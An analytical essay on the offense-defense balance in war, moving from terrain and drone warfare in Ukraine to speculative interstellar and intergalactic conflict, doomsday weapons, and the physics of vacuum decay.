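Blagden argues that whether a weapon favors attack depends on where an army will use it. American forces struggled in the jungles of Vietnam, but they might have found hidden enemies more easily if every unit had carried a thermal camera. Tanks could fight effectively in deserts only after engineers designed good enough sand filters for their engines.

Weather can also change the balance. Germany postponed its invasion of the Soviet Union from mid-May to late June 1941, largely because spring rain had flooded rivers and turned the ground to mud. The Germans' chances of advancing quickly improved as the ground dried, although the two countries' resources barely changed in those weeks.

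Armies can also get very different results from similar weapons on similar ground. Germany's rapid victory over France in 1940, for example, owed a lot to surprise and to French and British mistakes. Biddle found that strategy and tactics explain more than technology does. He calls the way an army uses its troops and weapons "force employment", which includes how well troops use cover, spread out and support each other. Blagden counts such skills as part of technology, because a weapon is of little use to people who don't know how to fight with it.

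Two mature powers would both know the best tactics, but terrain would still limit which ones they could use. A commander on a bare plain has less cover than an equally skilled one in a city. Both powers could also reshape the terrain, and the defender would usually have more time to do so.

### Drones and movement in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, cheap, widespread sensors and weapons have restricted how armies move. Soldiers call the most dangerous strip along the front the kill zone. In May 2026, the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* put its depth at 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line. Neither side had been able to gather a large force within 30 kilometers of that line. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* reported that a Ukrainian corps commander expected the zone to reach 30 kilometers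 by the end of the year.

Vehicles have the most trouble. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes driving within 15 kilometers of the front as difficult to impossible. One Ukrainian crew near Kharkiv keeps its tank under netting and uses it as a stationary gun, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026).

People on foot move very slowly when drones are overhead. In NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), a Ukrainian officer said that one group needed four hours to walk a kilometer because it had to hide whenever a drone came near. At that pace, crossing 20 kilometers would take 80 hours. Darkness doesn't hide them, since the drones carry thermal cameras.

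Russia has responded by sending forward groups of one to three soldiers. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, small groups may give the enemy more chances to attack, because they are exposed for longer and have nobody nearby to cover them. If a group had a 1 percent chance of being hit each hour, it would have a 96 percent chance of surviving a four-hour crossing, but only a 45 percent chance of surviving an 80-hour one.

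Because of these conditions, attackers have lost many soldiers to take little ground. Re: Russia estimates that a year of Russian attacks gained less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory, with more than 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded. The Institute for the Study of War calculated that Russia advanced by 9.8 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2025 but 2.9 in the same months of 2026, not counting areas where small groups had slipped through without taking control.

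Destroying things at a distance has become easier in the same period. In May 2026, Ukrainian drones were hitting Russian vehicles more than 160 kilometers behind the front, on roads that Ukrainian troops had no chance of reaching soon.

In Boulding's model, an army weakens gradually as it leaves home. In Ukraine, much of the weakening happens in the last 20 or 30 kilometers, and it affects both sides, since Ukrainian troops must also cross that stretch to reach their positions. The defender still has the advantage, because it can hold ground with a few people who hardly move. NPR reports that Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile in many places. They mostly stay underground and report Russian movements to drone operators farther back.

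Drones also make it harder to concentrate an attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, the attacker wins by massing its forces at a few points where the defender is weak. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis 2025) argues that large numbers of cheap drones challenge this principle, because massed forces are easier to find and hit.

Terrain can also shift the advantage back to the attacker. David Axe, who writes the newsletter Trench Art, reports that Ukraine's drones work best over open ground, while Russian infantry can hide from them in cities. An article in War on the Rocks recommends more tunnels and more netting over roads, which would help either side move.

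Attackers have also found ways to advance. In March 2026, Ukrainian armored vehicles got 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions. Ukraine had first attacked Russian air defenses and supply routes and used drones to gain local control of the air. It also benefited when SpaceX blocked Russian troops from using Starlink. The Institute for the Study of War expected more movement until Russia adapted, but in October NPR described a front line that had barely moved in four years.

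This evidence concerns two armies that keep surprising each other with new equipment. Technologically mature powers could not do that, but an attacker would still have to cross ground that the defender was watching.

### Automated supply and local production

Ukraine already uses ground robots to deliver ammunition and medicine and to evacuate the wounded. A fully robotic army would need no food or rest, and its commanders could accept losses that human troops would not. Distance would weaken such an army less, but its fuel and spare parts would still have to get past the enemy.

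An attacker could avoid most of these deliveries by producing what it needs at the destination. Suppose A lands automated factories and weapons worth 1 unit of strength, and they double every 30 days using local materials. They would match B's 80 units after about 190 days if B did nothing. If B noticed them after 60 days, it would face only 4 units. Doubling the distance between A and B would delay the landing but barely affect the growth after that. Local production would matter even more between stars, where a delivery could take years.

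The attacker would then spend most of the resources needed to overcome distance at the start. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* examines such entry costs with a model based on Boulding's gradient. In a laboratory experiment, higher fixed costs of entering a conflict made it more likely that each territory had a single owner. If landing a factory that can survive takes enough resources, borders between mature powers might therefore stay fairly stable even without a gradient.

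A factory also gives the defender something to attack. Schelling makes a similar point about the Vikings, who were hard to catch while they raided from ships. Once they settled in England, they had towns and fields that the English could burn. An attacker that wants to keep what it takes has to accept this risk, but one that only wants to destroy B doesn't need a factory and can send missiles from home.

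## War between star systems and between galaxies

Millidge considers a war between two equal civilizations, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each can use the energy of all the stars in its galaxy. The possible weapons are lasers, relativistic projectiles, and fleets that cross the gap and slow down on arrival. The defense against all three is to live in billions of scattered habitats that keep changing course. In a 2026 account, Wiblin agrees that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain.

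Some of the numbers behind this conclusion are wrong. With corrected figures, habitats still have a strong defense against projectiles, but they are less safe from lasers than either account suggests.

### Burning a planet from another galaxy

Millidge assumes the attacker has a beam of 10³⁵ watts, about the output of 260 million Suns or 1 percent of a large galaxy's starlight. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes a little over 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would need about 2 milliseconds. Millidge's figure of 10 microseconds and Wiblin's of "a few microseconds" are both more than 100 times too short. This makes little practical difference, because nobody could react in 2 milliseconds either.

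The width of the laser matters more. Millidge imagines arrays thousands of kilometers across that can hit a region of a few hundred kilometers. But diffraction would spread 1-micrometer light from a 1,000-kilometer array into a spot about 58 million kilometers wide. An Earth-sized spot would require an array 4.5 million kilometers across, about three times the width of the Sun, with all its light in phase. A 1,000-kilometer array would also have to emit 10²³ watts from every square meter, which no mirror could survive.

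*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of the essay's physics, also identifies the diffraction problem but overcorrects for it. It gives an array width of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters, when the formula gives about 10¹¹ for a spot a few hundred kilometers in radius. The review objects that signals travel too slowly to keep an array the size of a galaxy in phase during a battle. The attacker doesn't need such an array, because each star can power its own, and 260 million arrays can fire at the same spot on a schedule agreed in advance. Even one array with the Sun's full power could pull the Earth apart in about eight days.

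The attacker still has to know where the Earth will be. Its observations of the Earth will be 5 million years old when the beam arrives, so an error of 40 nanometers per second in the Earth's speed would cause a miss. The attacker could partly avoid this problem by hitting the whole orbit. About 73,000 Earth-sized spots fit along it, and a 10³⁵-watt beam could deliver enough energy to all of them in about three minutes. The attacker would still have to predict the Sun's path very precisely, but it could watch the Sun for millions of years first.

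### Flooding every place a habitat could be

A habitat can change course after the attacker has seen it. To be sure of a hit, the attacker has to cover every place the habitat could have reached by the time the beam arrives. If the habitat can change its speed by *v*, the attacker is at distance *D*, and it takes *F* joules per square meter to wreck the habitat, then:

energy needed = π × (*v* × 2*D*/*c*)² × *F*

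The beam passes through the whole depth of the region, so only the area the beam covers matters. The table assumes a speed change of 10 kilometers per second and a beam that delivers 10⁸ joules per square meter, twice the pulse that both sides in the 1987 dispute over missile defense thought could break a missile.

| Distance | Radius of the region to cover | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 light-year | 630 million km | 4 days of the Sun's output |
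| 10 light-years | 6.3 billion km | 1 year |
| 100 light-years | 63 billion km | 100 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 170 light-years | 65 billion years |

Moving the habitat takes far less energy than flooding the region. Changing the speed of a billion-tonne habitat by 10 kilometers per second takes at least 5 × 10¹⁹ joules. At one light-year, flooding the region takes 2.5 trillion times as much.

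This comparison is misleading if many habitats share the region, because the flood hits all of them. With 2.5 trillion habitats there, the defenders would use as many resources to dodge as the attacker uses to create the flood. Their combined mass would be about 40 percent of Earth's, which is small for a civilization that has taken planets apart for materials.

Habitats that stay near their star also limit how much the attacker has to cover. Flooding everything inside Neptune's orbit takes about 190 days of the Sun's output, whether the attacker is 10 light-years away or 1,000. An attacker with 1,000 Suns could do it in less than five hours. Attacks between neighboring stars also don't require extremely wide arrays. From 4 light-years away, an array about 8 kilometers wide could focus on an Earth-sized spot, though handling a star's power would take many such arrays. Putting all the light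 on a single habitat 8 kilometers wide would take an array as wide as the Earth.

A galaxy has a limited size too. The disk of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so flooding all of it takes at most 7 × 10⁴⁹ joules. Millidge's 10³⁵-watt beam would need about 22 million years to deliver that. All of Andromeda's starlight, roughly 10³⁷ watts, could do it in 220,000 years. Covering such a large space would take too much energy for a short war, as Millidge says, but these civilizations can plan for billions of years.

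Millidge and Wiblin also expect attacks to become hopeless at greater distances, which is only partly true for beams. A more distant attacker needs wider arrays and has to wait longer, but needs the same amount of energy to flood the whole galaxy.

Armor is the first of two good defenses against a flood. Under ideal conditions, a shield with 1 tonne of carbon per square meter could absorb about 600 times the energy assumed in the table. For a billion-tonne habitat with a radius of 5 kilometers, a flat shield facing Andromeda would make up about 8 percent of the mass. To overcome this armor, the attacker would need all of its galaxy's starlight for about 130 million years.

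The defender can also rebuild. If a flood takes hundreds of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, survivors have plenty of time to settle the areas it has already passed. The attacker could prevent this only by flooding the galaxy faster than the defender can recover, or by repeating the flood indefinitely.

Millidge also suggests sheltering important equipment behind a black hole. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* points out that this could be dangerous, because a black hole's gravity bends passing light inward and can concentrate it on the far side.

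### Pushing projectiles aside

A projectile is a better weapon against moving habitats because it can correct its aim on the way. But defenders would have warning, because light from the launch of a projectile traveling at 0.9c would reach the Milky Way about 278,000 years before the projectile did. This is slightly more than the 250,000 years that Millidge and Wiblin give.

The defender can make the projectile miss instead of destroying it or absorbing its energy. Millidge proposes using lasers to blind its sensors and burn material off one side, which pushes it the other way. A projectile that misses will probably never hit anything else.

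Suppose a 1-tonne projectile is heading for a habitat with a radius of 5 kilometers at 0.9c. Accelerating it took at least 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules. If a laser hits it 10 light-seconds away, 11 seconds remain before impact, so the laser has to give it a sideways speed of about 450 meters per second to make it miss. Burning off a tenth of its mass would be enough, and to do that the projectile would have to absorb only about 10¹⁰ joules.

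Most of the laser's light would miss, however. The projectile follows close behind its own light, so the defender's last useful observation is about 200 seconds old when the beam arrives. If the projectile has been swerving at 0.1 meters per second squared, it could be almost 400 meters from its predicted path. To cover everywhere it might be, the beam would have to be about a square kilometer in area, and a projectile with a frontal area of 1 square meter would intercept a millionth of the light. The defender therefore needs about 10¹⁶ joules, which is still only 1/12,000 of the energy the attacker spent.

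The attacker can reduce this advantage by splitting the projectile shortly before it arrives, so that the defender has to aim at each piece separately. In the table, every piece can still swerve as before, and the pieces are too far apart for one beam to hit two.

| Number of pieces | Mass of each | Energy the defender needs | Launch energy divided by defense energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 tonne | 10¹⁶ joules | 12,000 |
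| 1,000 | 1 kilogram | 10¹⁸ joules | 120 |
| 1 million | 1 gram | 10²⁰ joules | 1.2 |

Each 1-gram piece would still hit with the energy of 28,000 tons of TNT. But an engine and sensors would be hard to fit into something so small, and a piece that can't swerve is much easier to hit. Small pieces are also more vulnerable to the dust clouds that Millidge suggests placing along likely routes. At 0.9c, even a milligram of dust hits with the energy of 28 tons of TNT.

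Saturation is therefore a serious threat, mainly because the defender needs enough lasers ready at once. Even with plenty of energy, a defender with 1,000 lasers can lose if 10,000 projectiles arrive together. Millidge expects the attacker to aim the first waves at sensors and lasers, so that later waves meet less resistance.

Planets are much harder to protect. For the same sideways push to make the same projectile miss the Earth, the defender would have to hit it about 3.5 light-hours away. A laser on Earth would be using information almost three days old. Even if the projectile carried only enough fuel to change its speed by 1 kilometer per second, it could be more than 100,000 kilometers from its predicted path, and covering that area would take far more energy than the launch.

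The defender would need lasers closer to the projectile's path. If each station could cover a circle with a radius of 10 light-seconds, guarding every direction at that distance would take about 6.5 million stations. A mature civilization could probably build them, but they would use a lot of resources to defend one planet, and stations that far out would be targets themselves.

### Fleets that have to slow down

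To take over a galaxy, an attacker eventually has to send something that can stop there. Wiblin estimates that a fleet needs about as much equipment to slow down as it used to speed up. For a rocket, this estimate is far too low, because the fuel for the last part of the braking also has to be slowed during the first part.

If a rocket's exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping one tonne from 0.9c requires a rocket with a mass of about 2.5 million tonnes when braking begins. At 0.5c, that starting mass falls to about 240 tonnes, but the journey from Andromeda takes 5 million years instead of 2.8 million. Even a perfect engine that turned all its fuel into a beam of light would need a starting mass of 4.4 tonnes to stop one tonne from 0.9c.

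A ship could avoid carrying this fuel by using a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against the thin gas in space, but it would still have to shed its kinetic energy. A ship slowing from 0.9c over 1,000 years would lose an average of 3.7 gigawatts per tonne. Much of that energy could become visible as heat or radiation, which would expose a large fleet for centuries before it arrived.

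The attacker would do better to send tiny self-copying machines. Millidge imagines them landing in areas where bombardment has damaged the defender's sensors and using the wreckage as raw material. Once they had built their own lasers, they could attack with delays of hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions.

The defender would have to find these machines while they were still few. A 1-kilogram machine whose population doubled every year would grow to about a million tonnes in 30 years, and to more than the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, in 70. If building each kilogram released 100 megajoules of heat, as Freitas assumed for machines on Earth, the million-tonne population would give off about 2.4 gigawatts. The 10-meter telescope described earlier could detect that heat from beyond Neptune's orbit, so the defender would have about 40 years to act before the machines reached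 the mass of Ceres.

A defender with working telescopes around every star could detect the heat from an attacker's machines. Maintaining those telescopes would be easy in peacetime, but after a long bombardment, a single unwatched system could give the attacker a base. More efficient machines would also release less heat and stay hidden for longer.

### Surprise attacks and retaliation

In Millidge's scenario, the attacker maps the defender's galaxy for millions of years, then times its lasers and projectiles to hit at the same moment. Because the projectiles are slower, it has to launch them long before the beams, so it gives up complete surprise unless it can hide the launches. It won't learn what its first beams did until 5 million years after firing them, and until then it has to keep attacking without knowing what is left.

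*Colder Wars*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the strongest case that surprise would favor the attacker. An enemy could enter the outer Solar System undetected and push comets or larger bodies toward the Earth. The Kuiper Belt, the region of icy objects beyond Neptune, contains an estimated 70,000 bodies more than 100 kilometers wide, and the defender would have to watch them all. Blowing up an incoming body might not help, since the pieces would keep moving toward the Earth.

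The essay also considers a defender with powerful lasers. The attacker could bury its own lasers in the comet and use the ice to cool them. The defender then has to win completely before impact, while the comet's weapons only have to last until then.

This argument is stronger for planets than for habitats, which can move out of the way. It also depends heavily on the speed of the object. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light, an extreme version of the attack the essay describes, would take the Sun's entire output for about 25,000 years. A laser with the same power could break the Earth apart in about eight days.

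Comets moving at ordinary speeds take far less energy, but they are slow. One that falls toward the Sun from 40 times the Earth's distance takes about 46 years to arrive. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, which examines whether countries could use small asteroids and comets as weapons, argues that this slowness removes much of the surprise. The defender also has the easier task, because it can push the object in any direction that makes it miss. With ten years left, changing the object's sideways speed by about 2 centimeters per second would make it miss the Earth.

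Even a successful surprise attack might bring retaliation. In a 2013 paper on interstellar deterrence, Janne Korhonen used Cold War history to argue that a civilization would be unlikely to attack another only because it might one day become dangerous. The attacker could never be sure of destroying everything that might strike back. Korhonen also thought that a message from a young civilization might make a suspicious neighbor cautious, because the message could be a trap meant to expose aggressors.

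Millidge also recommends a second strike, but thinks it would do less damage than the first. An attacker that expects retaliation can spend millions of years scattering its own habitats before the response arrives. Retaliation would then mostly deter attackers with something they couldn't move. It would deter least if the attacker could shift the blame to a third power.

### Soft targets and unprepared defenders

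To be safer, a defender has to give up structures that would otherwise be the best to build. The most obvious example is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors that surround a star and capture most of its light. It can't move far from the star, and its collectors may destroy each other if they lose control.

*Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) examines how collisions could break up such swarms. According to The Debrief's *Kardashev Collapse*, Lacki found that most would not last long by cosmic standards without active maintenance, and that the effects of losing control of a structure as dense as a Dyson sphere "can be immediate".

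An attacker might destroy a swarm of solar collectors by disabling its guidance, using far less energy than it would take to burn every collector. Suppose a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun catches a tenth of the sunlight, and its collectors drift into random orbits within a layer as thick as the distance to the Sun. By the collision formula used for satellites, each collector would then hit another after about five months on average. Orderly orbits would delay the collisions, and a thinner layer would bring them sooner.

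Millidge's alternative is to remove the hydrogen from the stars and use it as fuel in moving habitats. This may waste less energy than it seems, because a star like the Sun burns only about a tenth of its hydrogen during the main part of its life. The larger problem is time, because taking the Sun apart would require as much energy as it puts out in roughly 30 million years, although the defender could speed this up by burning some of the hydrogen it had removed. An attacker in Andromeda could see the change and respond long before a project of that length was finished.

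A civilization is vulnerable until it has spread out, which humanity has barely begun to do. Wiblin notes that any galaxy-wide civilization with a good view of the Earth could probably destroy everything on it. Wiblin also thinks an attack in the next 1,000 years is very unlikely, since none has happened in the past billion years. This is reasonable evidence that such attackers are rare, though only people on a planet that survived could make the observation.

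Differences in resources also matter. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers whether the first group to build a Dyson swarm could outgrow everyone else. One reader doubted that the group's lead would be permanent, because moving power and information across planetary distances is difficult. But even a temporary lead could decide a war between neighbors if it were large enough to make up for attack requiring more resources than defense.

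### Near neighbors and distant galaxies

Anders Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are dangerous. If people live far enough apart, a missile might take months to arrive, so they could move out of the way. Millidge similarly expects the defender's advantage to be small between neighboring star systems and large between galaxies.

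The calculations support the idea that scale matters, but distance protects habitats that can leave their star much more than those that must stay near it. A settlement in deep space may therefore be safer from a neighbor than a planet is from a civilization thousands of times farther away.

This affects an argument against settling space. The philosopher Émile Torres expects distant colonies to develop into different species with different values. Messages between them would take years, so no central government could keep the peace, and each colony would have reason to fear the others. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains that Torres also rejects Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of an acceptable future. Torres prefers to make the worst outcome as good as it can be, and concludes that this rules out colonization.

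The political scientist Daniel Deudney also argues that expansion into space could make catastrophic war more likely, partly because the technology that moves an asteroid away from a planet can move one toward it. *Space settlement and the time of perils* accepts that settlement might create worse dangers than people already face, but argues that reducing existential risk could still be enormously valuable.

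The danger of war depends on attack requiring few resources, though Torres's argument about government does not. If every colony could defend itself with a small fraction of the resources needed to attack it, suspicion alone would give colonies little reason to strike first. The most worrying period would probably come early, when most people still lived on planets or around a few nearby stars. The colonies would already be too far apart to govern together but not yet spread out enough to be safe.

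The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was surprised to keep meeting people who say they are sure that space warfare favors the defender, as he describes in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). He worries about "locust-like" values, which would lead their holders to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most rivals can agree to avoid a wasteful arms race, but a locust would have no reason to agree, because it would value the expansion itself. Defenses would therefore matter more than diplomacy in dealing with one.

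In the online discussion of the talk, one reader estimated about an 80 percent chance that defense dominates in most respects. The reader meant that whoever reaches a region first can, with little effort, keep it from others who want its resources. The estimate is a personal judgment, not a calculation, and rests mainly on the resources and time needed to send an attack across space. It does not cover attempts to destroy the resources so that no one can use them. The reader named soft targets as one of the main reasons the estimate could be wrong.

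If that judgment is right, the first division of space could have lasting effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that groups might keep, for as long as they want, whatever star systems they first receive, buy or claim. The first claims could come quickly, because sending small, self-copying spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach might take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

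Defenders may have a greater advantage in wars between galaxies than in wars between star systems. Borders between galaxies could last for billions of years, because a conqueror would have to destroy scattered habitats and then land machines while the survivors watched. Inside a galaxy, attackers are closer, their information is more recent, and several star systems can combine their power against one. Owners there might keep their systems only if they could form alliances or move most of what they valued away from their stars.

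## Weapons that could destroy everyone

Scattered habitats are hard to destroy because an attacker has to hit many of them. A weapon that destroyed everything around it, including its owner, would remove this difficulty for the attacker. It would be useless for seizing anything, but it could serve as a threat.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a hypothetical "doomsday machine" that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would set it off automatically if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

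Someone who builds a doomsday device as a threat hopes never to use it, but someone else might want to use it. *Vacuum Decay*, an online post by the organizers of a survey of physicists, mentions glory and a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale as possible motives. Retaliation can't deter a person who wants everyone to die, so others have to keep that person from building or using the device.

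### Why a doomsday threat can fail

A doomsday device can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it before deciding to attack. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built one but not yet announced it when an American general orders an attack. Distance would cause a similar problem between galaxies. If a civilization in the Milky Way announced such a device today, a civilization in Andromeda would learn of it in 2.5 million years and might already have launched an attack by then.

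The enemy also has to believe the threat. The owner can't demonstrate the device by testing it, and the enemy may doubt that an owner who can still switch it off would let it destroy everyone. Making the device automatic reduces this second doubt but removes the last chance to correct a mistake.

Kahn rejected the machine mainly because nobody could control it well enough. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a war that would kill a tenth of humanity, for an average loss of 0.1 percent of humanity a year. A device that prevented all such wars but had a 0.1 percent chance each year of accidentally killing everyone would cause the same average loss. Over 1,000 years, it would have a 63 percent chance of going off and leaving nobody to rebuild.

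The closest real comparison is Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet retaliation system. It was much less extreme than Kahn's machine, because it would have fired ordinary nuclear missiles and left the final decision to an official. The Soviet government also kept it secret, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but couldn't deter an enemy. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993.

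### Weapons that could ruin a planet

The candidates below run from established physics to speculation.

| Candidate | State of the physics | Energy released | Reach | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-megaton or salted nuclear bomb | Well established | 4 × 10¹⁹ joules for the large bomb | Perhaps a planet, through fallout or smoke | Shelters, settlements elsewhere |
| 10-kilometer asteroid | Well established | 3 × 10²³ joules | One planet | Pushing it aside |
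| Strange matter | Hypothetical | Perhaps 10³⁸ joules or more for the Earth | Each body it touches | Keeping it away |
| Vacuum decay | Hypothetical | Grows as long as the decay spreads | Billions of light-years | Preventing it from starting |

In 1954, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb, 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested. By the cube rule, its blast would wreck ordinary buildings within about 110 kilometers, an area covering only about a 14,000th of the Earth's surface. To threaten everyone, it would have to spread fallout or fill the upper atmosphere with smoke that blocked sunlight.

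A salted bomb contains a material, such as cobalt, that becomes strongly radioactive in the explosion. Radioactive cobalt loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so about a thousandth remains after 53 years. People in well-supplied shelters could outlast the radiation, and a settlement on another planet would be safe.

An asteroid impact releases far more energy, and the attacker has to supply very little of it. A 10-kilometer asteroid moving at 20 kilometers per second carries about 75 million megatons. An attacker could change its speed by 10 centimeters per second by throwing material off it at 10 kilometers per second, which takes about 190 megatons. But the attacker would have to throw off 16 million tonnes, and the asteroid would already have to be on a path that passed close to Earth.

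In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system for deflecting asteroids could create a greater danger than the one it removed. An asteroid large enough to threaten everyone hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. If the yearly chance that someone will misuse the system to cause such an impact is more than 1 in 100 million, people are safer without it until they find an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. This argument is weaker if several powers can move asteroids, because the others would have time to push the asteroid away before it arrived.

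Strange matter may not exist. Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks, and some physicists have suggested that matter that also contains strange quarks might be more stable. If small lumps of this strange matter also attracted ordinary nuclei, they could convert everything they touched into more strange matter. Even if converting the Earth released only 1 million electronvolts per nucleon, the total would be more than 2 million times the energy needed to pull the planet apart.

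Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter, so strange matter that could convert a world is either impossible or very hard to make. It would also have to cross empty space to reach another planet. Jordan Stone of Imperial College London suggests in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* that settled star systems could watch for strange matter and repel it, for example with particle beams.

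### What a metastable vacuum is

Vacuum decay could spread through empty space. Physicists describe the world with quantum fields, which fill all of space. Particles are disturbances in these fields, and the vacuum is the state without particles. The vacuum is stable if the fields have the lowest energy they can have, and metastable if a barrier separates it from a state with lower energy, as when a ball rests in a hollow partway down a hill.

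*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay, compares the decay of a metastable vacuum to bubbles forming in a carbonated drink. A bubble of the lower-energy vacuum releases energy from its volume, but making its wall takes energy. If the wall is thin, a bubble of radius *R* takes a total energy of:

*E* = 4π*R*²*σ* − (4/3)π*R*³*ε*

Here *σ* is the wall's energy per unit area and *ε* is the energy released per unit volume. If both equal 1, a bubble of radius 1 takes about 8 units of energy to create, one of radius 2 takes 17, and one of radius 3 takes none. A bubble with a radius below 2 needs more energy to grow, so it shrinks and disappears, while a larger one releases energy as it grows and so keeps growing.

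In general, the critical radius is 2*σ*/*ε*. Quantum tunneling, which lets a system cross a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, can also produce a bubble of radius 3*σ*/*ε* from nothing. *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* derives this radius by setting the energy released equal to the energy of the wall. Tunneling happens less often when the barrier is thicker.

The energy released would push the wall outward at almost the speed of light. However far away the bubble started, a distant observer's warning would last roughly as long as light takes to cross the bubble's initial radius. Current particle physics suggests this time is about 10⁻³³ seconds.

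Particles inside the bubble would have different masses and exert different forces, so atoms as we know them could not exist. In 1980, Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia called vacuum decay "the ultimate ecological catastrophe". They added gravity to the calculation and found that the space inside would probably collapse, which ruled out the hope that some new kind of life might eventually develop there.

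### What particle measurements imply

Whether our vacuum is metastable depends largely on the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. The Standard Model, the best-tested theory of particles, predicts how the field's energy changes as the field gets stronger. Given current measurements, the energy rises to a barrier at around 10¹⁰ gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit physicists use for both energy and mass) and then falls below its present value. The largest particle accelerator reaches only about 14,000 GeV, so this prediction extends the theory far beyond the energies that experiments have tested.

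Whether the vacuum is stable depends strongly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, report that the vacuum is stable only if this mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives a measured value of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, which exceeds the limit by only about one standard deviation of the combined uncertainty.

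*Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024) also lists a more precise value of 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV. This is two standard deviations above the limit, but how the mass measured by this method relates to the mass in the theory is less certain. The measurements therefore favor a metastable vacuum without ruling out a stable one.

Even a metastable vacuum would be very unlikely to decay on its own. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz estimated in 2018 that it would last about 10¹³⁹ years, and at least 10⁵⁸ years with 95 percent confidence. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

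Experts disagree about how far to trust the Standard Model on whether the vacuum is metastable. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues surveyed 105 physicists, of whom 20 replied. The average probability they gave for metastability was 45.6 percent, but their answers varied widely. Seven gave 70 to 95 percent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts it. Another seven gave 10 percent or less, and many of them thought the theory was probably wrong at the high energies involved. The other six answered 50 percent, often to indicate that nobody could know.

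### What cosmic rays show about accidents

Accelerators concentrate energy in a tiny space, so physicists have asked whether one could start vacuum decay by accident. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays had been colliding at high energies for billions of years. The *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for a collider in New York, used their estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. The collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of a disaster.

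This argument has a gap. A collision that destroyed everything would leave nobody to count it, so survivors would find no such disasters in their past even if disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 by using the Earth's age.

If every region of space had a 50 percent chance of destruction every 100 million years, only about one in 1,000 would survive an extra billion years, so almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, although many similar planets could have formed long before. From this late date, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once every billion years. Accelerators add very few collisions to those in nature, so their risk must be far lower.

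Past cosmic-ray collisions are much weaker evidence about whether someone could trigger vacuum decay deliberately. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that starting a decay takes about 1,000 overlapping Higgs particles. The chance that two colliding particles produce this many in the right state is roughly *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴. On the most generous assumptions, fewer than 10⁷⁰ past cosmic-ray collisions had enough energy, so they would almost certainly not have started a decay even if a deliberate attempt could.

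Two-particle collisions are therefore safe in theory and practice. But 1,000 cosmic rays have never collided at once at such energies, so there is no natural evidence of what would happen if someone arranged such a collision.

### Whether anyone could do it on purpose

Strumia estimates the energy needed at only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight one meter. All of it would have to fit into a region billions of times smaller than a proton, in the form of Higgs particles moving inward as a single wave.

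Heating the region would not work, because hot matter strengthens the barrier. Higgs particles also decay almost immediately, and a machine that made them would also produce other particles that strengthen the barrier as heat does. Strumia describes the possible methods as unrealistic. Arranging the particles would take vastly more resources than supplying the 500 joules, so the energy requirement is a poor guide to the resources this weapon would need.

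Tiny black holes might also trigger decay, but physicists disagree about whether they would make it much easier. An accelerator built with existing methods would have to be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way to make one by colliding two particles.

*Destroying the universe* estimates a 70 percent chance that the Higgs field makes our vacuum metastable. If so, the essay gives an advanced civilization a 10 percent chance of being able to make the Higgs wave and a 6 percent chance of succeeding with black holes. Together, the three estimates imply a chance of about 11 percent, which the essay rounds to 10. It adds a 16 percent chance of another route through unknown physics, for a total of about 25 percent.

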